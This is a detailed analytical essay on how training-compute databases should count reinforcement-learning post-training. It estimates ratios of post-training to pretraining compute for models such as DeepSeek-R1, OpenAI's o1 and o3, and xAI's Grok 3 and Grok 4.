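Including R1-Zero's RL in R1's training compute gives a better picture of what it took to make R1, provided the entry lists what the figure covers. DeepSeek needed that RL to produce the reasoning that R1 learned to imitate, and it reported the runs together as R1's training cost. There is also a reasonable case for the narrower count. R1-Zero is a released model in its own right, so a database that counted its RL under both names would overstate DeepSeek's total. The text R1-Zero wrote is also synthetic data, and training compute normally excludes the compute used to generate such data.

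The same question comes up for the six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the same 800,000 samples. Fine-tuning the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, took between 3.6e21 and 5.4e21 FLOP. That model learned to reason from R1's output without any RL of its own, so its whole-pipeline figure would include no RL compute under the narrow rule.

### Other models with small RL stages

Epoch AI also worked out r for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with 253 billion parameters, from figures Nvidia reported. Its RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, or 1.5e23 FLOP at an assumed 30% utilization. Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4e25 FLOP, so r for the RL stage is about 0.4%. Epoch AI noted that RL utilization might differ from 30%. At 5–20%, r would be between 0.06% and 0.25%.

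Nvidia's RL stage took nearly as much machine time as all the work on R1, and the two models have similar benchmark scores. Yet the ratio is several times higher for R1, mostly because Nvidia started from a model that had used about 12 times as much compute as V3. A low ratio can result from a base model that used a lot of compute as well as from a small RL stage.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a small RL stage of 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, the midpoint judged by eye from a chart in Microsoft's report, which gives about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the RL took about 4e19 FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Adding 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation would raise this to about 5e19 FLOP, still below 0.01%.

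Neither ratio covers all of post-training. Before RL, both developers used supervised fine-tuning on data that came partly from other companies' reasoning models. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. As with the smaller versions of R1, some of the RL behind these models was done on other models, and neither ratio counts it. For this reason, Epoch AI warned that these examples might not be very informative about frontier models, whose developers had no stronger reasoning model to copy.

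MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used 512 H800 chips for three weeks to train its M1 model with RL. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts this at 258,048 GPU-hours, 1.8 times the total for R1. At 5–20% utilization, that is 4.6e22 to 1.8e23 FLOP. The guide also lists 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, which took about 2.1e24 FLOP for a model with 46 billion active parameters. RL therefore used 2–9% as much compute as continued pretraining, and a smaller percentage of all pretraining compute, since the 2.1e24 FLOP excludes the original training of the base model.

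### Post-training budgets of a tenth or more

DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, which is at least 266,000 GPU-hours if measured against V3's pretraining. That is nearly twice the total for R1. The share of operations may be smaller than the share of cost, because V3's pretraining reached 34% of the chips' 16-bit peak and RL may run at a lower rate. If most of the post-training was RL at 5–20% of peak, 10% of the pretraining cost corresponds to 1.5–6% of the pretraining operations. DeepSeek did not give an upper limit, so the true ratio could be higher.

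*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a process that makes the total hard to define. From one base model, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, programming, search and other areas, each with large-scale RL. The final model was trained on data generated by the specialists, then went through another round of RL. As with R1-Zero, the final model used the specialists' text but not their weights. The reported budget probably includes the specialists, since it refers to the whole post-training framework. A tracker that followed the narrow rule would have to leave them out, but lacks the figures to do so.

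The value of r also depends on where the boundary between pretraining and post-training is drawn. Before post-training, DeepSeek trained the model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. With 37 billion active parameters, that took about 2.1e23 FLOP, or 6% of V3's original pretraining. DeepSeek calls this stage continued pretraining, and the usual definition also counts it as pretraining. But if the post-training budget was close to 10%, this stage may have used more operations than all of post-training, in which case counting it as post-training would more than double r.

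Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about nine days. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1.376 million H100-hours for the whole of Olmo 3.1, which equals 56 days on 1,024 chips. If the team had all the chips reserved throughout, everything else took about 47 days, and post-training took about 19% as long.

This figure is an upper limit for the released model because the nine days include trial runs at every stage, which the team needed because theory gives less guidance for post-training than for pretraining. Evaluation also took a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers to the test questions. A strict count would exclude both the trial runs and the evaluation, but the nine-day total doesn't show how much to subtract. Other developers publish even less. For example,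 the same comparison lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million H100-hours, with no breakdown by stage.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which documents a much smaller project to build a model for Indian languages, gives the clearest record of compute by stage. It lists the GPU-hours for each step that led to the released model, excluding tests, retries and discarded runs. Continued pretraining took about 35,300 GPU-hours, supervised fine-tuning 17,205 and RL 763. Post-training therefore took 51% as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining, and 96% of those were for supervised fine-tuning, so a tracker that added only RL compute to pretraining compute would miss nearly all of this model's post-training.

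The 51% is not comparable with the ratios for DeepSeek because the developers started from an existing model and their list omits the hours spent training it. Adding those hours to pretraining would lower r, probably by a lot.

### Post-training that exceeds pretraining

In February 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, announced Composer 1.5, a coding model whose post-training used more compute than its pretraining. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's post-training must have used more than about 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

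This is the first of these cases where r exceeds 1, so the whole-pipeline figure is more than double the pretraining-only one. But the claim comes from a product announcement that doesn't give the number of operations, the GPU-hours or even the name of the base model. Cursor also doesn't define "compute". If it compared machine time, the ratio in operations could be well below 1.

Cursor built Composer 2.5, which followed in May, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives a more specific ratio, with 85% of compute going to "additional training and RL". That leaves 15% for the base model, so the later training used 5.7 times as much compute. Cursor did not train the base model, so the 15% presumably relies on an estimate of Moonshot's compute.

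It is unclear how much of the 85% was post-training, because "additional training" could include continued pretraining. Cursor did continued pretraining on Composer 2, which uses the same base, before RL, and may have done the same for Composer 2.5. If a third of the 85% was continued pretraining, then all pretraining, including the base model's, was 43% of the total and post-training was 57%, so r would be 1.3. With no continued pretraining, r would be 5.7.

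Either way, using the figure for Composer 2.5's base model, Kimi K2.5, would understate its total training compute by a factor of 6.7 (0.8 orders of magnitude), well outside the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" records. Using the base model's figure for R1 would be off by about 3% at most, or 16% on the unrealistic assumption that the chips ran at full speed.

### The disclosed ratios

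The table lists post-training as a percentage of pretraining. The entries differ in both their units and what they include, so two models can switch order when compared on the same basis.

| Model | Date | Ratio to pretraining | Unit | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1, first estimate | Early 2025 | About 20%, now untenable | FLOP | Epoch AI |
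| DeepSeek-R1, all disclosed runs | January 2025 | 5.5% | GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-R1, all disclosed runs | January 2025 | 0.8–3.2% | FLOP | Calculated from DeepSeek's GPU-hours at 5–20% utilization |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, RL only | 2025 | Under 1% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning, RL only | 2025 | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's step counts |
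| MiniMax-M1, RL only | 2025 | Under 9% | FLOP | Calculated from GPU-hours in *Buy versus Build an LLM* at 5–20% utilization |
| Olmo 3 32B | Late 2025 | At most 19%, trials included | Elapsed time | Calculated from Ettinger and colleagues and *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | "Compute", undefined | Cursor |
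| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Up to 570%, perhaps with continued pretraining | "Compute", undefined | Cursor |
| Indic reasoning model | October 2026 | 51% of continued pretraining only | GPU-hours | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |

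## o1 and o3: a tenfold increase of an undisclosed amount

OpenAI has disclosed how much it scaled up training from o1 to o3, but not how much compute it used for either model. Its livestream for the release of o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, included a chart of training compute against scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The final version of o3 appears at ten times the compute of the final version of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis includes, and the chart gives no number of operations.

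The estimate for o3 depends on whether the axis counts total training compute or only RL compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, the model outsiders usually assume OpenAI started from. If o1's total was at least that large and o3's was ten times o1's, o3 used at least 3.8e26 FLOP, not far below Grok 3. If only the RL compute grew tenfold, o3's total could be just a few percent above o1's.

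### What the axis counts

Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, argued that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 but scores about 25% on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can't get a quarter of them right by guessing, and even the leading models struggled with the contest until late 2024.

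If the axis showed total compute and o3's total was 4e25 FLOP, the earliest version of o1 would have used 4e21 FLOP, about 1/200 of the compute for Llama 2 70B. A model trained that little could hardly solve any of the problems. OpenAI would also have had to make many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, which would be an odd way to develop a reasoning model. If the axis shows RL compute instead, the early points represent a fully pretrained model at the start of its RL.

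The written announcement supports his reading. OpenAI (2025) described retracing the path of pretraining, "this time in RL", and reported "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Inference-time reasoning refers to how long the model reasons when answering, which is separate from training compute.

It is less clear how OpenAI measured the RL, and Josh You acknowledged that nobody outside the company knows. The axis could show operations or machine time, and it may include discarded rollouts. If it shows machine time, and utilization fell as the rollouts got longer, the increase in operations was smaller than tenfold.

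OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed more since. It has updated the announcement several times, to correct benchmark results and to note that o3 is no longer available in ChatGPT, but the page still doesn't give an absolute compute figure or name the base model. According to Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, OpenAI first published its o1 training curve without numbers on the compute axis, and a later version added only relative ones.

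### What "ten times" does to the total

If o1 and o3 had the same amount of pretraining, and r is o1's post-training ratio, then:

o3's total ÷ o1's total = (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

The result can be anywhere from just above 1, when r is very small, to nearly 10, when RL uses far more compute than pretraining. The table shows three values of r, chosen as illustrations rather than estimates. Its totals assume that both models started from GPT-4o and that Epoch AI's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o's pretraining is correct.

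| o1's ratio | o3's ratio | o1's total | o3's total | Increase from o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.8e25 FLOP | 4.2e25 FLOP | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.0e25 FLOP | 5.7e25 FLOP | 43% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.6e25 FLOP | 1.1e26 FLOP | 150% (2.5 times) |

The total for o1 varies by less than 20% between the first row and the last, but the same uncertainty changes o3's total by a factor of 2.7, which is enough to affect its rank relative to GPT-4.5.

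The formula treats all of o1's post-training as RL that grew tenfold. But both models also had ordinary post-training to shape their style and behaviour, which probably didn't grow as much. If ordinary post-training took another 1% of pretraining compute for each model, the increase in the first row would still be 9%.

Each further tenfold increase in RL compute would add more to total training compute. Ord calculates that once RL compute matches pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Josh You expected that at the pace set by o1 and o3, RL compute would reach the level of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

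### Evidence on the size of the RL stage

Ord's own view is close to the first row. He puts the total training compute of the first reasoning models at "something like 1.01x" that of their base models, and uses an increase from 1.01x to 1.1x as an example of what the step from o1 to o3 might have required. He doesn't derive the 1.01. For o3, he relies on the "widely believed" claim that its RL used much less compute than the roughly 1e25 FLOP of pretraining.

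Dario Amodei gave an earlier hint in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he described RL budgets as small at every company. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was "enough to get huge gains". DeepSeek-V3's training cost about $6 million for 3e24 FLOP, so at that rate $1 million buys 5e23 FLOP, or 1.3% of the GPT-4o estimate, and $0.1 million would buy 0.13%. RL would get fewer FLOP per dollar because its utilization is lower.

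These sums are weak evidence about o1 and even weaker evidence about o3. You was unsure whether Amodei had a particular model in mind, and Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so he was presumably guessing from his own company's data. His essay also came out about three months before o3's release, and it said in the same passage that companies were quickly scaling up RL spending toward hundreds of millions of dollars. At most, the essay suggests that by January nobody had reached that level of spending, which would have meant around 1e26 FLOP.

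Amodei also wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale". DeepSeek has since disclosed the machine time for R1, which allows a rough check, but the result depends on what "similar scale" means. If o1's RL used as many operations as R1's post-training, 2.6e22 to 1.0e23, r would be below 0.3% on a base model the size of GPT-4o, and o3's total would be at most 2.4% above o1's. If o1 instead had the same r as R1, 0.8–3.2%, o3's total would be 7–28% above o1's.

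The second version is probably better. You thought o1 was a larger model than R1, because it costs more to run. A larger model needs more operations for every token it generates, but also for every token of pretraining. If the two developers used similar numbers of tokens at each stage, the ratios would therefore be similar even though the operation counts differed. Neither version accounts for the possibility that OpenAI simply did more RL than DeepSeek.

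DeepSeek's disclosure also weakens an argument in You's article. He inferred that the RL compute of o1 and o3 was probably not many orders of magnitude below the compute of the largest training runs, which had passed 1e26 FLOP, because two other reasoning models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had used more than 1e23 FLOP for RL. With DeepSeek's actual GPU-hours and utilization of 5–20%, neither model's RL compute exceeds about 1e23 FLOP. OpenAI could still have used far more than either developer, but the two examples now show only that a good reasoning model is possible when RL uses a thousandth or less of the compute of the largest training runs.

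In estimating OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that training each of the early o-series models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train its base model, which it presumed to be GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. Those figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles of its estimate. The range covers o1 and the preview of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024, but not the version of o3 released the following April.

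Combining this range with the chart's tenfold increase gives a much wider range for the released o3. If o1's ratio was between 0.01 and 0.3, o3's was between 0.1 and 3, and its total was between 4.2e25 and 1.5e26 FLOP. The upper end is probably too high. Epoch AI used the same range for o1 and the o3 preview, so if the preview had already received most of the additional RL, o1 would have to be near the bottom of the range for the preview to be within it.

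A note to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. With GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, the upper limit for o3 is 6.3e25. On a base of 3.8e25, the ratio is then at most 0.66 for o3 and 0.066 for o1, which would rule out the last row of the table but not the second.

This limit constrains the ratio of RL to pretraining compute only if the base model's compute is known, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1e25 to 5e25. At the low end, o3 could have used five times as much compute for RL as for pretraining without exceeding the limit, but at the high end it could have used at most 0.26 times as much. Epoch AI also doesn't explain in the note how it arrived at the comparison. It may have assumed that OpenAI built o3 on a model of GPT-4o's size and that the RL stage was modest,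 in which case the comparison isn't independent evidence for either assumption.

In a May 2025 talk, transcribed in Chinese as *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts showed a slide on which GPT-4o's compute was all pretraining, o1 had some RL compute and o3 had perhaps a little more. He called the slide schematic but directionally right. He then described a future in which RL compute would dominate, which suggests that it didn't yet do so for o3. SemiAnalysis likewise wrote in June 2025 that laboratories were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining.

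The evidence therefore favours a ratio of a few percent or less for o1, and a total for o3 closer to the first two rows of the table than to the last. But most of this evidence comes from outsiders who had little information beyond R1, the chart and one another's estimates.

### The base model

All of these totals also depend on which pretrained model OpenAI applied RL to. SemiAnalysis states as fact that OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the presumed base in its spending estimate, but in its list of large models it says only that o1 and o3 probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. OpenAI did not name the base of either model in its announcement of o3.

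In December 2024, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, quoted in *o3 oh my*, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with RL and presented o3 as further progress by the same method. His description is consistent with o1 and o3 sharing a base model, but it doesn't rule out a newer base for o3.

In *What is o3's base model?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed using o3's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, as a clue. If the full o3 knew about events after 2023, the participant would consider that convincing evidence that its base model was not GPT-4o. The cutoff of the smaller o3-mini might not help, because OpenAI could have made o3-mini by training an older, smaller model to imitate o3.

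Even a later cutoff for the full model would not prove that o3 had a new pretraining run, because a developer can add newer text in mid-training without repeating the original pretraining. o3 could have been trained on text from 2024 and still have inherited most of its compute from GPT-4o. The extra tokens would then count toward o3's pretraining compute, so the assumption of equal pretraining would be slightly wrong.

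In *What o3 becomes by 2028*, written soon after the December preview, Vladimir Nesov considered it plausible that OpenAI had pretrained o3's base model with 8e25 to 4e26 FLOP, or 2 to 10 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Even the low end is above the limit that Epoch AI later gave for o3's entire training. If Nesov was right, o3's pretraining may also have been larger than o1's, and the formula above would not apply.

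### What a database would record

Under a pretraining-only rule, o3's entry would be the figure for its base model. If that is GPT-4o, then GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all be listed at 3.8e25 FLOP, and a chart would show a flat line from May 2024 to April 2025. The line would correctly show that OpenAI hadn't scaled up pretraining, but it would leave out all the compute that went into the tenfold increase, and a reader might credit the whole improvement between the models to better algorithms.

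Epoch AI inferred the 3.8e25 figure from GPT-4o's benchmark scores, so it isn't a clean measure of pretraining compute either. The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, which is larger than the effect of adding o3's RL in the first two rows of the table.

A whole-pipeline entry would require multiplying this uncertain figure by a guess. A ratio of 0.1 would give 4.2e25 and a ratio of 0.5 would give 5.7e25, a difference of only 0.13 orders of magnitude. Replacing GPT-4o with the largest base that Nesov considered would move the entry by a full order of magnitude under either rule. Learning which base model o3 used and how large it was could therefore improve the entry more than learning how much RL OpenAI did.

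Epoch AI enters no figure for o3 and labels the record "Speculative". This avoids false precision but leaves out what the chart shows. A more useful record would name the presumed base model, give a range for total compute, and note separately that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1. If OpenAI disclosed the number of operations behind one point on the chart, analysts could work out the RL compute of both models.

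## Grok 3 and Grok 4: equal machine time is not equal compute

Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5e26 for Grok 4, a difference of only 9%. But when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, five months after Grok 3, it claimed to have done RL on the scale of pretraining. If both models had the same pretraining and RL doubled the total, Grok 4 would have taken about 9e26 FLOP. Most of the disagreement depends on whether xAI was comparing operations or machine time, which it has never specified.

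### What xAI claimed at the launch

In *Grok 4* (2025), a written announcement on its website, xAI says it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Memphis. It credits new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in compute efficiency, and says the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The announcement doesn't give the number of operations, the GPU-hours or how compute was split between training stages.

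The order of magnitude most likely refers to RL alone, since the passage is about the RL run. xAI also published a chart of scores rising with compute on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. According to Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a machine transcript of the launch livestream, the model began with a single-digit score and ended up solving a quarter of the problems without tools. Most models scored in single digits when the test came out, so the starting score is consistent with a model that had already finished pretraining.

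At the livestream, Elon Musk said that training grew by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which made it "100 times more training than Grok 2" (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, instead compared Grok 4 with its rivals and claimed that it used ten times more RL compute than any of them.

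Press reports added two more versions of the claim. The Information reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which is a reasonable interpretation of "previously" but isn't what Ba said. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a newsletter article, applied the increase to training as a whole, which would make Grok 4's total more than ten times Grok 3's.

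A tenfold increase in total compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 is not physically plausible. Ten times Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP is 4.6e27 FLOP, which would take 200,000 H100s about nine months at full 16-bit speed and almost two years at 40% utilization. Colossus had been running for only ten months when xAI released Grok 4, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the cluster started with 100,000 chips and passed 200,000 only in May 2025.

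Musk's factor of 100 appears to come from multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL, but the compute of the two stages should be added. If Grok 2 took one unit of compute, Grok 3's pretraining took ten. Grok 4 took the same ten for pretraining, plus at most another ten for RL if its RL compute matched its pretraining compute. Its total would then be about 20 times Grok 2's, not 100 times.

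The idea that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had equal pretraining comes from taking the livestream's opening slide literally. Read that way, the slide also shows as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4, but its unit is unclear. The announcement's phrase "at pretraining scale" is even vaguer, because it could refer to the number of chips in use at once. Fortune (2025) summarized the progression as next-token prediction for Grok 2, pretraining for Grok 3 and reasoning for Grok 4, which makes next-token prediction and pretraining sound like different stages.

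Some commentators took the slide to mean equal GPU-hours, and some suggested that both models might share one pretrained base, partly because xAI charged the same prices for them. Musk said at the livestream that Grok 4 used version six of xAI's foundation model, but he didn't say which version Grok 3 used. Equal pretraining compute doesn't require a shared base, since xAI could have pretrained a second model of similar size on a similar number of tokens.

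### Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4

xAI hasn't disclosed Grok 4's active parameters or number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate its training operations. Epoch AI instead scaled up its figures for Grok 3's hardware use to estimate that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours. It also estimated that the training cost $490 million and used 310 GWh of electricity.

Epoch AI calculated the cost and electricity figures from the hours, so neither figure can confirm them. It estimated electricity by multiplying the hours by the chip's maximum power draw of 700 watts, then adjusting for other equipment, for cooling and power conversion, and for average use at three quarters of the peak. It estimated cost in two ways, and both gave $490 million. One method multiplied the hours by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, and the other used hardware depreciation and the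 price of electricity. Their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours, because doubling the hours would roughly double all of these figures.

Epoch AI's explanation doesn't state how much of the 246 million hours was RL. The scale-up from Grok 3 presumably includes RL, but the explanation doesn't give the size of that scale-up or the utilization that connects the hours to 5e26 FLOP.

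The hours and the operations are hard to reconcile. An H100 can perform at most 9.89e14 16-bit operations per second, so the most that 246 million hours could supply is:

246,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 = 8.8e26 FLOP

A total of 5e26 therefore implies 57% utilization, above Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% for large training runs. Even 4.5e26, the lowest total that rounds to 5e26, would require 51%. RL should pull the average down, since its utilization is lower.

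If Grok 4 was trained in 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's two figures for it are incompatible with an even split of machine time between pretraining and RL. With that split, if RL ran at 10% utilization, pretraining would have to run at 104% of the 16-bit peak, which is impossible. Even if RL ran at 20%, pretraining would need 94%.

xAI hasn't disclosed which number format it used. Training in 8-bit would double the peak and lower the implied average utilization from 57% to about 29%. If half the hours went to RL at 10% of the 8-bit peak, pretraining would have to average 47%. That is possible in principle, but DeepSeek reached only about 17% of the 8-bit peak when it pretrained V3.

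Another possibility is that Epoch AI estimated the operations and the hours separately, without requiring them to match. Its warning about xAI's vague statements applies to both figures. DataHub's copy of the database's structure shows columns for chip-hours, number format and utilization. The values behind the Grok 4 estimate would settle the question, but without them the 57% remains unexplained.

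### Equal hours or equal operations

A rival estimate that circulated after the launch puts Grok 4 at about 3e26 FLOP of pretraining and 6e25 FLOP of RL. The pretraining figure assumes that 100,000 H100s ran for about three months at 40% utilization, or 211 million GPU-hours. The RL figure assumes the same number of GPU-hours at a fifth of the utilization. So r would be 1 in GPU-hours but 0.2 in FLOP.

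The one-fifth figure comes from API prices. For Grok 4, xAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading input resembles pretraining, and generating output resembles RL. Reading and generating take about the same number of operations per token, so if prices are proportional to machine time, each operation takes about five times as long when generating output as when reading input.

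But RL also updates the weights, and that step can run about as efficiently as pretraining. Suppose an operation takes one unit of time in pretraining and in the update, but five in generation. Generating a rollout token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 10 units, and learning from it takes 6 FLOP per parameter, or 6 units. RL then performs 8 FLOP in 16 units, half the rate of pretraining. If pretraining runs at 40% utilization, RL would run at 20%, not 8%, and equal hours would mean r is 0.5.

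That calculation leaves out idle time while the last long rollouts finish and while checkers run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero seems to have reached 3.5–5% utilization, although xAI might have achieved a higher rate with better infrastructure. Prices also include a profit margin that may differ between input and output tokens. A range of 5–20% covers most of these possibilities.

The table holds pretraining fixed at 3e26 FLOP and 211 million GPU-hours, and varies the meaning of "equal" and the RL utilization. All percentages are relative to the H100's 16-bit peak.

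| What is equal | RL utilization | RL GPU-hours | RL compute | r in GPU-hours | r in FLOP | Days of RL on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 5% | 211 million | 3.8e25 FLOP | 1 | 0.13 | 44 |
| GPU-hours | 8% | 211 million | 6.0e25 FLOP | 1 | 0.2 | 44 |
| GPU-hours | 20% | 211 million | 1.5e26 FLOP | 1 | 0.5 | 44 |
| Operations | 20% | 421 million | 3.0e26 FLOP | 2 | 1 | 88 |
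| Operations | 8% | 1.05 billion | 3.0e26 FLOP | 5 | 1 | 219 |
| Operations | 5% | 1.69 billion | 3.0e26 FLOP | 8 | 1 | 351 |

The times in the last column make equal hours more likely than equal compute. xAI released Grok 4 about 140 days after Grok 3, so the runs in the final two rows would not have fit between the releases. Even with all 200,000 chips on RL for the whole period, xAI would have needed at least 12% utilization to match 3e26 FLOP. The real minimum was higher, because the cluster reached 200,000 chips only toward the end. xAI was also using chips for other work. Musk said at the Grok 4 launch that training of the next foundation model, version seven, would finish in a few weeks.

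Equal GPU-hours would have taken only about six weeks on the full cluster, or three months on half of it. GPU-hours are also a natural unit for a company to use internally, since they determine a run's cost and how long it occupies the cluster. Equal operations are still possible. xAI could have started RL before it released Grok 3, and 20% utilization would have been enough if most of the cluster was available.

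The sixfold efficiency gain could fit either reading. xAI may have meant that it got more operations out of each GPU-hour, which might put its RL utilization near the top of the range, or that the model learned more from each operation, in which case utilization might not have changed. The tenfold increase could also already include the gain, so that operations may have grown less than twofold, but this seems less likely because the announcement lists the two separately.

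Ba's comparison with rivals doesn't narrow the range much. The obvious rival is o3, whose post-training ratio is uncertain. If that ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5 on a base model of 3.8e25 FLOP, ten times o3's RL compute would be between 3.8e25 and 1.9e26 FLOP, which gives an r of 0.13 to 0.63 for Grok 4. Ba was presumably also guessing about his competitors' compute.

### Checking Grok 4 against Grok 3

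These calculations give 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3's pretraining, but Epoch AI's figure is 4.6e26. At 40% utilization, 4.6e26 FLOP would take 323 million H100-hours, or 135 days on 100,000 chips. Colossus came online in September 2024 and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so a run of that length would have filled most of the time between those dates.

Reports disagree about how many chips xAI used to train Grok 3. After Musk announced that pretraining was complete with ten times the compute of Grok 2, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI had used about 100,000 H100s. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the same newsletter as the Grok 4 article, gives 200,000. If xAI added chips during the run, 4.6e26 would be easier to reach. That figure may also include the RL for the reasoning version of Grok 3, since Epoch AI doesn't list the stages separately.

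A report on UNU's website (UNU, 2025) also gives 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, but it seems to be machine-written and is therefore weak evidence. At 40% utilization, those hours would give 2.8e26 FLOP, close to the rival estimate, while 4.6e26 FLOP would require 65% utilization. If the GPU-hours figure is right, Epoch AI's figures imply utilization that is too high for both models. This might mean that xAI trained in 8-bit or that the operation counts are too high.

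If Grok 3's pretraining compute was Epoch AI's 4.6e26, an equal amount of RL would bring Grok 4 to 9.2e26. That is more than the 8.8e26 that 246 million hours could supply at full 16-bit speed, and nearly twice Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 for Grok 4. If instead half of that 5e26 were pretraining, Grok 4's pretraining would have used 2.5e26, barely more than half of Grok 3's figure, so the two models would not have had equal pretraining.

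Epoch AI's figures fit a small RL stage better. If Grok 3's 4.6e26 is all pretraining and Grok 4 had the same amount, 4e25 of Grok 4's total of about 5e26 is left for RL, and r is 0.09. But the difference between these two uncertain numbers is smaller than the rounding error in "about 5e26". If the actual total were 5.5e26, r would be 0.2, so the 9% gap in the database is not a reliable measurement of Grok 4's RL.

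The rival estimate, which assumes equal machine time for pretraining and RL, implies 421 million hours in total, compared with Epoch AI's 246 million. At the same price per hour, training would have cost about $840 million instead of $490 million. The difference in operations is much smaller, because with RL at 20% utilization the total is 4.5e26 FLOP, 10% below Epoch AI's figure. So a database entry of 5e26 could be about right even if the estimates of cost and electricity are far too low.

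Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised its figure for either model. It names Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 1e26 FLOP. In September 2026, it still gave Grok 4 approximately 5e26 FLOP, so more than a year of discussion had not produced better inputs for the estimate.

### How far apart the two models are

The next table compares the models under each way of counting. All rows except the last assume that both models had 3e26 FLOP of pretraining and that Grok 3's RL was a tenth of Grok 4's, as The Information reported. The whole-pipeline increase is then (1 + r) ÷ (1 + r/10), a formula like the one for o1 and o3, where r is Grok 4's ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

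| What the figure counts | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Increase | Shift, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.0e26 FLOP | 3.0e26 FLOP | None | 0 |
| Whole pipeline, equal hours, RL at 8% utilization | 3.1e26 FLOP | 3.6e26 FLOP | 18% | 0.07 |
| Whole pipeline, equal hours, RL at 20% utilization | 3.2e26 FLOP | 4.5e26 FLOP | 43% | 0.15 |
| Whole pipeline, equal operations | 3.3e26 FLOP | 6.0e26 FLOP | 82% | 0.26 |
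| Machine time, equal hours | 232 million GPU-hours | 421 million GPU-hours | 82% | 0.26 |
| Epoch AI's recorded figures | 4.6e26 FLOP | About 5e26 FLOP | About 9% | 0.04 |

A pretraining-only database would show the two models as tied. Grok 4 would no longer be the sole largest known training run, and readers who saw only that figure would miss xAI's main change. A whole-pipeline database would put Grok 4 ahead, but the margin would depend mostly on the utilization an analyst assumes for RL. With equal hours, raising that assumption from 8% to 20% increases Grok 4's lead from 18% to 43%.

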